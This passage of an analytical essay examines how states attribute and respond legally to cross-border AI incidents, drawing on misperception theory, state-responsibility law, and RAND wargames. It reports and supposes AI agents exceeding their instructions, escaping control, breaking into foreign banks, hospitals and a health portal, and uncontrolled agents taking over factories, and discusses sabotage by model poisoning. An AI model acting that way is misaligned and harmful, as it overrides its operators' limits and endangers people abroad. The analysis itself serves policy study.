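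Jervis thought that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. In his view, leaders had wrongly expected a major hostile act more often than they had been lulled by a potential aggressor. Some officials regard suspicion as their job, and others feel that it is the safe choice. People who do not see themselves as a threat also find it hard to believe that anyone fears them. Jervis offered this as an impression from history and did not count cases. He also warned that correcting the bias might not be worthwhile, since wrongly trusting an enemy can do more harm than wrongly suspecting a friend.

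Governments also see other states as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than they are. They see only what the other side did, so they infer a rational plan behind it, although they know that nobody could explain their own policies that way. In the late 1880s, the United States and Germany were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their representatives on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own people were obeying instructions and that the other side's acts were official policy. An AI agent that exceeds its instructions puts its government in a similar position, except that the government may not know the agent exists.

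Jervis also argued that a state that suffers harm tends to believe the other side intended it. In *War and Misperception* (1988), he wrote that when another state does something unexpected and unwelcome, decision-makers usually conclude that they misread its motives and seldom that they misread its situation. In an AI incident, that situation might be a badly configured test that nobody in the other state's government had heard of.

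People also forget that evidence for their theory may fit another theory equally well. In April 1940, the British and Norwegians detected German ships heading towards Norway. They expected the Germans to try to break through the blockade into the Atlantic, and the ships' course seemed to confirm it. But ships invading Norway would initially have taken the same course. Jervis thought the British and Norwegians were too confident in their interpretation, though he did not think it foolish.

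Recent concerns also affect how people interpret events. In November 1941 Washington told General Short at Pearl Harbor to expect "hostile action", meaning an attack from outside. Short took it to mean sabotage, which he already considered the main danger. A cybersecurity agency that has spent the month chasing foreign spies will probably be quick to suspect them in a new incident.

### Accepting a false excuse

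The opposite mistake is to believe a government's innocent explanation for something it is hiding. In April 1979, anthrax began killing people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten meat from infected animals. American intelligence agencies suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city, which would have meant that the Soviet Union was violating the 1972 treaty against biological weapons.

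The meat explanation was reasonable because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock and animals near the city had died of it. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had followed the dispute for years, found it plausible when Soviet doctors presented it in the United States in 1988. The government maintained its denial until May 1992, when Russian President Boris Yeltsin said that the military had caused the outbreak.

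Meselson took a team to the city the following month. They started from an official list of the dead, interviewed relatives and survivors, and marked on a map where each victim had been during the day. Most had been in a narrow strip running south from the military compound. Sheep and cattle had died in villages further along the same line, up to about 50 km away. Weather records showed that a north wind had blown along that line on Monday, April 2, shortly before people began to fall ill. Tissue samples that two local pathologists had kept through the years of secrecy showed that the victims had breathed in the spores. Bad meat would have infected people wherever it was sold or eaten, not just downwind of the compound.

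The team published its findings in 1994, fifteen years after the outbreak. Able people had believed a false excuse for a long time, mainly because foreigners could not visit the city where the evidence was. The Soviet state could invent a story about a butcher, but it could hardly have arranged for the deaths to line up with the wind direction in the weather records. For an affected state investigating an AI incident, the equivalent of those records may be logs on the suspect's own servers.

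Sverdlovsk was also an accident, since nobody meant to release the spores, but the excuse concealed the weapons programme that had made them. Similarly, a government could truthfully say that an AI agent had escaped and leave out that it had built the agent to break into foreign power stations.

### Two stray missiles

On the evening of March 9, 2022, a supersonic cruise missile from India flew more than 100 km into Pakistan and came down near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's military announced the intrusion the next day. India said nothing publicly until March 11, when it blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, expressed regret and ordered an inquiry.

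Jervis's hypotheses don't always hold. They predict that Pakistan would have seen India's missile launch as planned, and the two countries have fought several wars and both have nuclear weapons. But Bloomberg reported that Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile back and held off because something about the launch seemed wrong. A single unarmed missile that hits nothing makes little sense as an attack, and nothing followed it. Pakistan still called India's explanation inadequate and demanded a joint investigation, which India refused. In August, India dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure. The dismissals were better evidence of an accident than the apology because India had to give something up, but they came more than five months after Pakistan had to decide what to do.

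This was an easier test than it looks, because if the missile had carried a warhead and hit a school, Pakistan would have had the same technical evidence of an accident but much stronger reasons to disbelieve it.

On November 15, 2022, during a large Russian missile attack on Ukraine, a missile fell on a grain facility in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border, and killed two men. Poland belongs to NATO, whose members promise to defend one another. The Polish foreign ministry announced that the missile was Russian-made and summoned the Russian ambassador. The Associated Press, citing an unnamed American intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, but withdrew the story the next day.

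By then, the Polish president and NATO's secretary general had said that the missile was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile that had missed its target during the Russian attack. Ukraine and Russia both used the same Soviet-designed air-defence missile, so a "Russian-made" missile could have come from either country. Knowing that an AI agent ran on a Chinese model would be about as informative. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, at first insisted that the missile was not Ukrainian, which shows that even a friendly government may reject an innocent explanation.

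Przewodów fits Jervis's account fairly well for the first few hours, when commentators and at least one official saw the explosion as a Russian act. Physical evidence corrected the mistake quickly. NATO was watching the area closely and could work out the missile's path, and Polish investigators had the wreckage. Pakistan had likewise tracked the Indian missile. Nothing comparable tracks an AI agent from launch to target, so a wrong first impression of an AI incident could last much longer.

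### Outages that nobody planned

Officials may also mistake several unrelated faults for one campaign. In November 2026, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency all had problems within days of one another. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that these seemed to arise from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the latest outages were linked or caused by hostile actors. Conspiracy theories still spread on social media, and *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) describes panic buying.

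A cluster like this is memorable, but it is less unusual than it seems. If big outages happened at random, once a week on average, any given week would have only about a 0.4% chance of five or more. Over a year, though, the chance of at least one such week would be about 17%.

The November outages may not have been fully independent either. AI tools were finding software flaws faster than before, and organisations were hurrying to patch them, which can break things. Failures in several places would then have had a common cause, even though nobody had planned them. An analyst who mistook that link for coordination would be making the mistake that Jervis described.

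The American government's engineers could examine the failed updates because the systems were its own, but a foreign government watching the same week had no such access. It would also have been wrong to rule out hostile activity, since a cyberattack breached an unclassified CIA system that month, according to Grantham-Philips and colleagues.

### When the developer state suspects sabotage

The developer state may be as puzzled as the affected state. For example, its engineers might discover that their model has broken into a foreign bank but not know whether the model was badly trained or a rival tampered with it.

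Some strategists expect rivals to do that. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if one country came close to developing superintelligence, an AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. They would do so because the country could use the AI to dominate them, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Their methods could range from quietly spoiling a training run, the long computation that produces a model, to physically attacking data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy.

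Covert sabotage would be attractive partly because a training run can disappoint for ordinary reasons, which gives a saboteur cover. Some attacks also leave few signs. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make their readiness to sabotage widely known, so that rivals do not mistake an attempt to stop a dangerous project for the start of a war.

Others also think this outcome is possible without anyone choosing it as a doctrine. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a regime of threatened sabotage may be the default, and lists model poisoning, or corrupting what a model learns, as one possible method. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the race between the United States and China as a game. If the game is played once, mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other,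 whatever its rival does. That result depends on the assumed payoffs, so it shows how the incentives could work but does not measure them.

If rivals openly threaten to disable each other's AI projects, a real malfunction will look like sabotage. In the worked example, such a threat raises the starting probability of sabotage, and the evidence barely changes that probability if sabotage leaves few signs. If a failure looks the same whether or not someone caused it, a government that put the probability of sabotage at 0.1 before the investigation will still put it at 0.1 afterward. A government that had already moved to 0.5 because of a rival's public threats will stay at 0.5, and its generals may want to retaliate.

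Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that AI attacks would be hard to attribute. A country under nuclear attack could be fairly sure who had fired, but an advanced AI could imitate another country's code and communications, and an autonomous swarm might have no clear operator to punish. They also doubt that states could agree on which developments justify sabotage, and warn that even a limited attack on a data centre could escalate.

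Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because it works by disrupting a project before it becomes dangerous. A developer can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. They add that intelligence services already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, and that the race to superintelligence creates the tension with or without their proposals. Those proposals include agreed escalation steps, talks about which projects are unacceptable, and ways to verify what each side is doing.

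The reply is sound as an account of deterrence, but it does not help with accidents, because a threat that works without attribution gives a state whose AI system malfunctions no way to clear an innocent rival. Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that states would suspect each other anyway. Even so, a public doctrine of sabotage would give officials a ready explanation for every failure. Inspections could show that a rival is not training a forbidden model, but they could hardly show that its spies had not tampered with another state's model.

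Some critics worry about mistakes at an earlier stage. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines that the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips, concludes that China is surging ahead and starts sabotage, when China was only preparing a national cloud service. A government that can't see a rival's projects clearly could also miss a real breakthrough. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats a warning from an earlier essay with two RAND colleagues that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, and that both build up their own defences and their ability to attribute attacks. Either country could easily break such a promise, so by itself it should lower suspicion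 only a little.

It is unclear whether a race without threats of sabotage would be safer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that both deterrence by sabotage and an unrestrained race raise the risk of nuclear escalation, but leaves open which raises it more.

A developer state can also mistake sabotage for an accident. The designers of Stuxnet made Iran's centrifuges fail in ways that looked like bad parts or incompetence, and the New York Times later reported that the Iranians had dismissed staff over the failures. A company whose model has caused a scandal is tempted to do the opposite and blame tampering by a foreign power, which is a much more comfortable explanation than its own carelessness.

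To check for sabotage, engineers can compare the model's files with earlier copies, look for hidden instructions in the material it read, and give it the same task many times on clean machines. If the model misbehaves only on the original machines, tampering there becomes more likely, though a faulty setup is also possible. If it misbehaves on the clean machines too, the cause is probably in the model or its instructions, but someone could still have poisoned the training data months earlier.

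The developer state would then have to persuade the harmed country that someone had tampered with the agent. Officials there would see a foreign government blaming an unnamed third party based on its own company's tests. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reported that, after the Hugging Face intrusion, a handful of cynics accused OpenAI of using a scare story to advertise the power of its technology. OpenAI was admitting fault in that case, and a claim of tampering would be harder to believe.

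## When a state answers in law for an AI incident that began on its territory

Even if both governments agree that an incident was an accident, the affected state may want the other to stop it, explain it and pay for the damage. Whether it has a right to any of this depends on legal attribution, the finding that conduct counts in law as a state's own. Tracing an agent to its operator is factual attribution, and either kind can be established without the other. OpenAI has admitted that its agent got into Australia's health portal, but OpenAI is a private company, so its acts are not automatically those of the United States. In 1949, by contrast, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, held Albania responsible for mine damage to British warships, although nobody had proved who laid the mines.

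Victims can also sue the company in ordinary courts, and prosecutors can charge it, but it is unclear whether they would succeed. Hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*). *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds gaps in liability, especially for model developers. Hugging Face decided not to sue OpenAI for now, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026).

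The rules for states are mostly in the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as binding custom. Under article 2, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The commission had officials, soldiers and rebels in mind, so lawyers now have to work out how the articles apply to AI agents.

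### A ministry, a contractor and a laboratory

Suppose a finance ministry runs an AI agent to look for undeclared income abroad. The agent's instructions forbid hacking, but it breaks into a foreign bank. Article 4 treats the conduct of a state's organs, such as its ministries, armed forces and police, as the state's own. Under article 7 this remains true if the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys orders. In an old case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman named Caire, took him to their barracks and shot him. Mexico was held responsible for the killing because the officers had used their official status and the means that came with it. Spain argued for the rule in 1898 by pointing out that foreigners could seldom prove whether an official had acted on orders. That argument is even stronger for AI agents, because a government could blame any intrusion on a misbehaving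 model.

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies article 4 to military cyber commands and concludes that attribution does not depend on who or what carried out the action. That seems right, since the command chose to deploy the system. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* is therefore too broad when it states that agents' actions are not directly attributable to a state. This is true of most agents that companies run, but not of agents run by a ministry.

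A military contractor is harder to classify. Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that the law empowers to exercise some governmental authority, such as a private firm that guards prisoners. A railway company with police powers acts for the state when it arrests someone, but not when it sells tickets. If a statute lets a contractor carry out cyber operations abroad, the state answers for those operations, even when the contractor's agent exceeds its authority. Article 5 does not apply to a contractor that only builds and tests software for the army, because that contractor is selling a product.

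The affected state would then have to rely on article 8, under which private conduct counts as a state's if the people involved were acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. Mačák, who has written on the article's use in cyberspace, argues that instructions, direction and control are separate standards, and that meeting any one is enough. If an army tells a contractor to copy a foreign ministry's files, its state is responsible for the copying. It is less clear who is responsible if the contractor's AI agent also wipes the ministry's backups. The commission thought that a state giving lawful instructions to private people does not generally take on the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully, but that a state in effective control of an operation cannot escape responsibility by showing that someone ignored an instruction. This gives governments an unfortunate incentive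 to hand risky work to contractors, since doing so can reduce their legal exposure.

By default, a state is not responsible for what a private laboratory's agent does when the laboratory is working on its own project. Neither subsidies nor state ownership alone changes this. In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. The ICJ held in 1986 that this support did not make the contras' abuses American acts, because Nicaragua had not shown that Washington had effective control of the operations in which they happened. In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test of "overall control", but in 2007 the ICJ declined to use it for state responsibility. A government that had only paid for research on agents would fall far short of either test.

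A state can also become responsible afterwards. Under article 11, private conduct becomes the state's to the extent that the state acknowledges and adopts it as its own. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the Iranian government endorsed the occupation and kept it going, and the ICJ treated the continuing occupation as an act of Iran. Merely admitting that something happened is not adoption, so a government can tell its neighbours that a local laboratory's agent is loose, and apologise, without legally adopting the agent's acts. It would be much more likely to be held responsible if it left the agent running because the stolen files were useful.

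| Who runs the agent | Main rule | Does the state answer when the agent exceeds its instructions? |
|---|---|---|
| A ministry or the army | Articles 4 and 7 | Yes, if the agent was doing official work |
| A contractor with governmental authority | Articles 5 and 7 | Yes, while the contractor is using that authority |
| A contractor working to the army's orders, without such authority | Article 8 | Only if the act was an integral part of an operation that the state directed or controlled |
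| A private laboratory on its own project | Usually none, unless the state adopts the conduct under article 11 | Not for the agent's acts, though perhaps for its own lack of care |

Article 8 is about a state's control over people, so it makes more sense to ask whether the state controlled those who launched the agent, and the operation they launched it for, than whether it controlled the agent itself. If the state controlled those people and that operation, their later inability to stop the agent should not prevent attribution, or the least careful states would have the best defence. A lawyer for the state could reply that the commission excluded conduct that was only incidental to an operation and had escaped the state's direction, and that a runaway agent fits this description. But the commission was thinking of people who make their own choices. No international court has yet had to choose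 between these readings.

### Which obligation the agent breached

An act is wrongful under international law only if it is attributable to a state and breaches one of that state's obligations. If the ministry's agent has broken into a bank, the affected state must therefore also name an obligation that the intrusion breached, and the usual candidate is respect for sovereignty. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of cyber operations by a group of international lawyers, gives two ways to violate sovereignty: infringing a state's territorial integrity, and interfering with or usurping its inherently governmental functions. An agent that stopped a tax office from collecting taxes would probably be interfering with such a function.

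It is unsettled whether a state must intend to violate another state's sovereignty to breach its obligation to respect it. In *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Tsvetelina van Benthem imagines a state whose defensive AI model mounts an operation against another country without the knowledge of the people deploying it, and asks whether the obligation contains any element of intent. The related rule against intervention fits such a case poorly because it prohibits coercion, which is hard to commit unintentionally.

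Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, explains the dispute as a trade-off in which a state that accepts the rule gains protection from foreign intrusions but loses some freedom to operate on other countries' systems. A state with capable hackers may therefore be reluctant to complain about sovereignty when a foreign AI agent enters its own ministries' systems.

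### Due diligence

When a private laboratory's AI agent causes the damage, the affected state's best argument is usually that the other state breached its duty of due diligence. This duty requires a state to take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to others from its territory. Because the other state is responsible for its own failure to act, the affected state doesn't have to show that the laboratory was acting on that state's behalf.

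The duty's best-known source is the *Corfu Channel* case. In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove that Albania had laid the mines, but the ICJ held in 1949 that every state is obliged not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. Control of the territory alone did not prove that Albania knew about the mines, but the court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence because it could not investigate there freely. Albania had been watching that coast closely, and the court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without its knowledge. Albania should have warned the ships and had not tried to. The court awarded Britain about £844,000, and the two governments did not settle the debt until the 1990s.

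*Trail Smelter* is closer to an AI company's position, because a private business caused the harm through its ordinary operations. A smelter in British Columbia gave off sulphur dioxide that damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington state. An arbitral tribunal held in 1941 that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause injury by fumes in another, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. The tribunal awarded compensation, limited the smelter's emissions and required instruments to record them. However, Canada had agreed by treaty to let the tribunal decide the case, which makes it a weaker precedent for a state that has made no such agreement.

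States disagree about whether the duty is binding in cyberspace. The *Tallinn Manual* treats it as binding where a cyber operation from a state's territory affects another state's rights and has serious adverse consequences. It says a state can breach the duty if it should have known about the operation, but records a majority view against any general obligation to monitor networks in advance. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan have also said that the duty is binding. The United States and Britain, both home to leading AI laboratories, are not persuaded that states have accepted such a rule, and neither are Israel and New Zealand.

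In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, agreed on a set of voluntary UN norms. Under these norms, states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts committed with information technology, and should respond to appropriate requests for help when malicious acts hit another state's critical infrastructure. The wording fits accidents badly. Strictly speaking, only states and international organisations can commit an "internationally wrongful act", so a private company's agent cannot, and an agent looking for test answers is hardly malicious.

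Staff of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, write in Just Security that international law "arguably" obliges states to take care over AI agents that people develop and deploy on their territory. In their view, the duty also protects companies and individuals abroad, and it covers malfunctions as well as misuse. The organisation's own policy brief is less cautious and lists preventing cross-border harm among governments' existing obligations. The United States rejects the rule, so "arguably" is the more accurate description for now.

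If a developer state does owe this duty, what it must do depends on whether *Corfu Channel* or *Trail Smelter* is the better model. Under *Corfu Channel*, the duty begins when the state knows of the danger, so it would probably have required nothing of the US government during the Australian intrusion in June 2026. That rule also gives governments a reason to avoid finding out. *Trail Smelter* would require more, because it supports a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, and after that summer's disclosures no government could say that an escape by a test agent was unforeseeable.

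Reasonable care might then mean having the legal power to order a company to halt an agent and keep its logs, and an office that answers foreign requests at any hour. Just Security's post adds testing before and after release, systems for detecting failures, limits on what agents can access, and human oversight of high-stakes decisions. A small state that only hosts a data centre could not do all of this and would not have to, because the standard depends on what a state can reasonably manage. A developer state could not recall an open-weight model once it was published, so it would have to take care beforehand.

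### Protest, payment and self-help

An affected state has several lawful replies, and some of them do not require another state to have done anything wrong.

| Reply | Must the other state have broken the law? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Protest, or an unfriendly but lawful step such as expelling diplomats | No | The step must not breach a treaty or other obligation |
| Claim for reparation: restoring things as they were, compensation, or an apology | Yes | The wrongful act must have caused the injury |
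| Countermeasure: an otherwise unlawful act meant to make the wrongdoer comply | Yes | No force; proportionate, temporary and as reversible as possible; normally only after a demand and an offer to negotiate |
| Plea of necessity: breaking an obligation to escape a grave danger | No | It must be the only way to protect an essential interest and must not seriously impair another state's |
| Self-defence, including by force | It must have carried out an armed attack, though some states would also act against private attackers | Necessary and proportionate; the state must report it to the UN Security Council |

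States often pay for lethal mistakes without admitting that they broke the law. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and the United States later paid China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million for the victims. It also paid the families of those killed when the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Payment of this kind may be the most realistic outcome for an AI accident, because the two governments can settle without agreeing on whether the state exercised due diligence.

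Countermeasures are riskier because a state that takes them and is wrong about who was responsible becomes the wrongdoer, even if it acted in good faith. In the second version of the weapons-laboratory example, officials put the chance of an attack at 0.55 after reading the logs. Countermeasures taken on that basis would be almost as likely to be wrong as right. Countermeasures are also meant to apply pressure, not to punish, so a state cannot lawfully take them against one that has stopped the agent and paid for the damage.

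A state can invoke necessity without identifying who caused the danger, which makes it attractive in the first hours of an incident. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and began spilling oil. Britain tried other remedies and then bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. The government gave no legal justification but stressed the extreme danger, and no state protested.

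Courts apply the plea of necessity strictly. Hungary invoked it to justify abandoning a dam project it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia, and the ICJ rejected the argument in 1997, partly because Hungary had other ways to deal with the dangers it feared. A state cannot rely on necessity if it has another lawful remedy, even a more expensive one, or if it contributed substantially to the danger. The danger must be real, not just feared by officials. Some uncertainty about how it will develop is acceptable if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the danger. Even when the plea succeeds, the state may owe compensation to those it harms.

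### Whether an accident can be an armed attack

The UN Charter allows a state to defend itself by force if an armed attack occurs. The ICJ counts only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks, so an accident that is not a use of force cannot be an armed attack.

Most writers think a use of force has to be intentional. *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (Buchan, 2026) lists Corten, Henderson, Pobjie, and Gill and Tibor-Szabo among them, and distinguishes three things they might mean: a state must intend to hit the particular target, to use force against the particular country, or only to use force against somebody. If an AI agent sent to spy unexpectedly wipes a hospital's records, the state that owns it has not used force under any of the three.

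Buchan disagrees with all of them, as Ruys and Brownlie did before him. He argues that the prohibition is about effects, so a state breaches it if its system causes sufficiently serious harm, whatever anyone intended. An intent requirement would leave victims of faulty AI systems without protection, and they could rarely prove intent.

Buchan's evidence from state practice is mixed. China called the Belgrade bombing a violation of international law "whether deliberate or not", but it never expressly cited the prohibition on force. Iran insisted that shooting down its airliner by mistake would have been no less unlawful, though it also accused the US warship's crew of gross negligence. Recent statements on cyber operations support Buchan's position more strongly. Australia and New Zealand consider effects that a state intended or reasonably expected, and the African Union refers to expected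 effects.

Causation limits this strict approach. The harm must be one that would not have happened without the state's conduct, and in Buchan's account it must also be close enough to that conduct in law. One test of closeness is whether a reasonable state would have foreseen the harm. *Artificial intelligence, causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (internationallaw.blog, 2026) notes that AI tools can now model how damage would spread through electricity, water and telecommunications systems. A state with such tools will find it harder to argue that a blackout was unforeseeable.

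The *Oil Platforms* judgment suggests the opposite. In October 1987, during the Iran-Iraq war, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and the following April a mine damaged an American warship. The United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms after each incident and claimed self-defence. The ICJ ruled in 2003 that the United States had not proved Iran responsible for either incident. It added that even if Iran had fired the missile, it could not have aimed at that particular ship from more than 100 km away, and could only have set the missile to hit some target in Kuwaiti waters. The court also found no evidence that Iran had laid an earlier mine with the specific intention of harming American vessels.

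An AI agent that enters whatever network helps with its task resembles that missile. On the court's reasoning, the country it happens to hit has not suffered an armed attack. But the passage is short, and it may mean only that an attack needs a particular victim. William Taft, then the US State Department's legal adviser, objected that international law has no such requirement, because a state should be able to stop missiles fired indiscriminately at shipping. The court left open whether the mining of a single warship could justify self-defence.

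The *Tallinn Manual* discusses a case very close to a loss-of-control incident, in which one state spies on another's computers and unexpectedly causes significant damage. Some of its experts would not call this an armed attack. The majority thought intention was irrelevant and only scale and effects mattered, but they warned that the victim would have trouble showing that a forcible reply was necessary. That limit is sensible, because bombing a data centre is unlikely to be necessary if the other government is trying to switch off its own agent. Neither China in 1999 nor Iran in 1988 replied to a lethal mistake with force in the name of self-defence, which also suggests that states treat such events differently from attacks.

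When there are many small incidents, each may be too minor to count as an armed attack on its own. *The Accumulation of Events Doctrine in Contemporary Challenges* (Lubin and O. Y., 2026) argues that the law should take account of the cumulative injury from campaigns of AI-enabled ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until it pays. Adding incidents together makes sense if one group is behind them all. In *Oil Platforms*, though, the ICJ considered the incidents together and still found no armed attack on the United States. With escaped AI agents, a state could end up treating a dozen unrelated faults as an armed attack, even though nobody had carried one out.

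### An agent from A, servers in B, hospitals in C

Suppose a private laboratory in state A has lost control of an agent running on rented servers in state B. The agent has got into hospital systems in state C and is overwriting drug records, and surgeons have begun to cancel operations. C has the technical means to disable the servers remotely. May it do so without B's consent?

C should first ask B and the company that owns the servers. If B agrees, there is no legal problem. The company can also suspend a customer without breaking international law. The hard case is when neither has answered after, say, six hours.

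C's simplest argument is that it needs no justification, because on the British view a remote operation that does not coerce B or amount to force breaks no rule of international law. However, most states that have taken a public position treat sovereignty as a rule, and C would have to accept that other countries could carry out similar operations on its own servers. Disabling machines in B is also much more intrusive than looking at them.

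C could justify the operation as a countermeasure only if B had committed a wrongful act, presumably by breaching its duty of due diligence. B could breach that duty only after it received C's message or should have noticed the agent itself. If B then refuses to act, C has a fair argument, and the articles allow urgent measures before negotiations. C has no such argument if B's engineers are looking for the right machine. A government that has denied that due diligence is binding would also find it embarrassing to rely on it. Carelessness in A does not help C's case, because a countermeasure against A cannot excuse a breach of B's rights.

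Necessity suits the facts better. Working hospitals are an essential interest, the danger to them is grave and already present, and C does not have to prove who owns the agent or that B is at fault. It is harder for C to show that disabling the servers is the only way to protect them. C's hospitals could disconnect from the internet instead, and C could not reject that option because of its cost. But disconnecting would not be a real alternative if it also endangered patients by cutting doctors off from test results. C would also need reason to believe that the agent had no copies elsewhere, since switching off the servers in B would otherwise achieve little.

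The same servers may hold the records of B's own hospitals. The plea of necessity would then fail, because C would be saving its patients at the expense of B's. The plea would also be in serious doubt if C's operation counted as a use of force, because lawyers disagree over whether necessity can ever excuse one. Buchan accepts that impairing how computers work can be a use of force if the impairment is serious enough. His broad reading would strengthen C's complaint about the agent, but it would also limit what C may do in response.

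Self-defence is C's weakest ground. C would argue that patients are dying, that scale and effects determine what counts as an attack, and that a state may act on the territory of a country that is unwilling or unable to stop one. Every step is controversial, because a private laboratory launched the agent, nobody intended the harm, and many states reject the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. Six hours of silence is also weak evidence that B is unwilling or unable to act.

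*Corfu Channel* is also a warning for C. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the mines from Albanian waters without Albania's consent. The ICJ held that this violated Albanian sovereignty, even though Albania had failed in its duties. C's situation would differ because it would be trying to keep patients alive, while Britain was mainly collecting evidence.

C is probably allowed to act under necessity if B has not responded, the hospitals cannot safely disconnect, and the operation is narrow. Suspending the agent's account would be much easier to defend than disabling the whole data centre, and leaving the disks intact would preserve the logs. C should tell B exactly what it did and offer to pay for any damage. C would still be taking a political risk, because B's engineers might see only that a foreign government had broken into their country's servers.

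## Responding before the cause is known, and the risk of escalation

C knew at least that an AI agent was loose and where it was running. Other leaders may know only that people have died, that something has attacked computer systems, and that a hostile country could have done it. No real government has yet faced that situation in an AI incident, so the most direct evidence comes from exercises in which people play government leaders.

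### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND ran Robot Insurgency, its exercise about the fictional attack on Los Angeles, four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Smith and colleagues published the results that October. In each two-hour session, the players acted as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president on national security. A facilitator played the national security adviser.

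The cyberattack that killed 26 people in the first turn hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants, and other countries reported similar attacks. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents, whose goals were unknown, had carried out the attack, spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories.

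The players' plans in the first turn depended on whom they suspected, and they thought these plans largely excluded one another.

| Suspected culprit | What players wanted to do | China's part in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Welcome partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly, before the agent spread | Essential partner |

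In all four sessions, players also wanted to know what further attacks might come. They said that uncertainty about this would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive steps, even disruptive ones. A simple calculation shows why. Let *a* be the probability that the suspected state launched the attack, *L* the cost of holding back if it did, and *W* the cost of striking it if it did not. Striking looks better than holding back when

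*a* > *W* / (*L* + *W*).

If a mistaken strike would do three times as much harm as mistaken restraint, leaders should strike only if they are more than 75% sure. If fear of further attacks then triples *L*, the harm from mistaken restraint, the threshold falls to 50%, even though nobody has learned anything new about the culprit. Officials who put the chance of an attack at 55%, as in one version of the weapons-laboratory example, would now favour striking. But the formula leaves out the option of waiting a few days for better evidence, which will often be the best choice.

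The players also worried that China or another state would take advantage of the chaos, and asked for ways to deter this. A government might therefore put its forces on alert even if it believed the attack was an accident, and the other state would see the alert without knowing the reason for it.

Games like this can show which questions people argue about, but they are weak evidence of what a government would do. Robot Insurgency had 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former American officials. Eleven of those officials were in the fourth session and only one was in the third. The other 33 players were analysts, 15 of them junior. Smith and colleagues do not report how many players favoured each response, and RAND made small changes to the scenario between sessions. *Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, larger RAND exercise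 about an accidentally released, AI-designed virus, with 119 participants in ten sessions.

Nobody played China, so the sessions could not show how Beijing would have interpreted an American alert or responded to a strike. The players also learned the cause for certain after a week. OpenAI and Hugging Face needed nine days to establish the cause of a much smaller incident, even though they were cooperating.

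### Exercises in which the culprit was known

In Cyber Surprise, another exercise in the RAND series, the players knew which rival they faced, so they could discuss their response without first deciding whom to direct it at.

However, knowing which rival is involved does not settle how to respond. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, 2025) ran three wargames about cyberattacks on the United States. The players agreed that recovery at home came first, though in the China scenario they were eager to leave it to domestic agencies. They disagreed about whether to retaliate sharply abroad. The researchers want to run more games to test separately how the number of deaths, the certainty of attribution and the rival's strength affect the response. They expect players to choose a strong military response only after many deaths, and to be more cautious towards a near-equal than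 towards a weaker country such as Iran.

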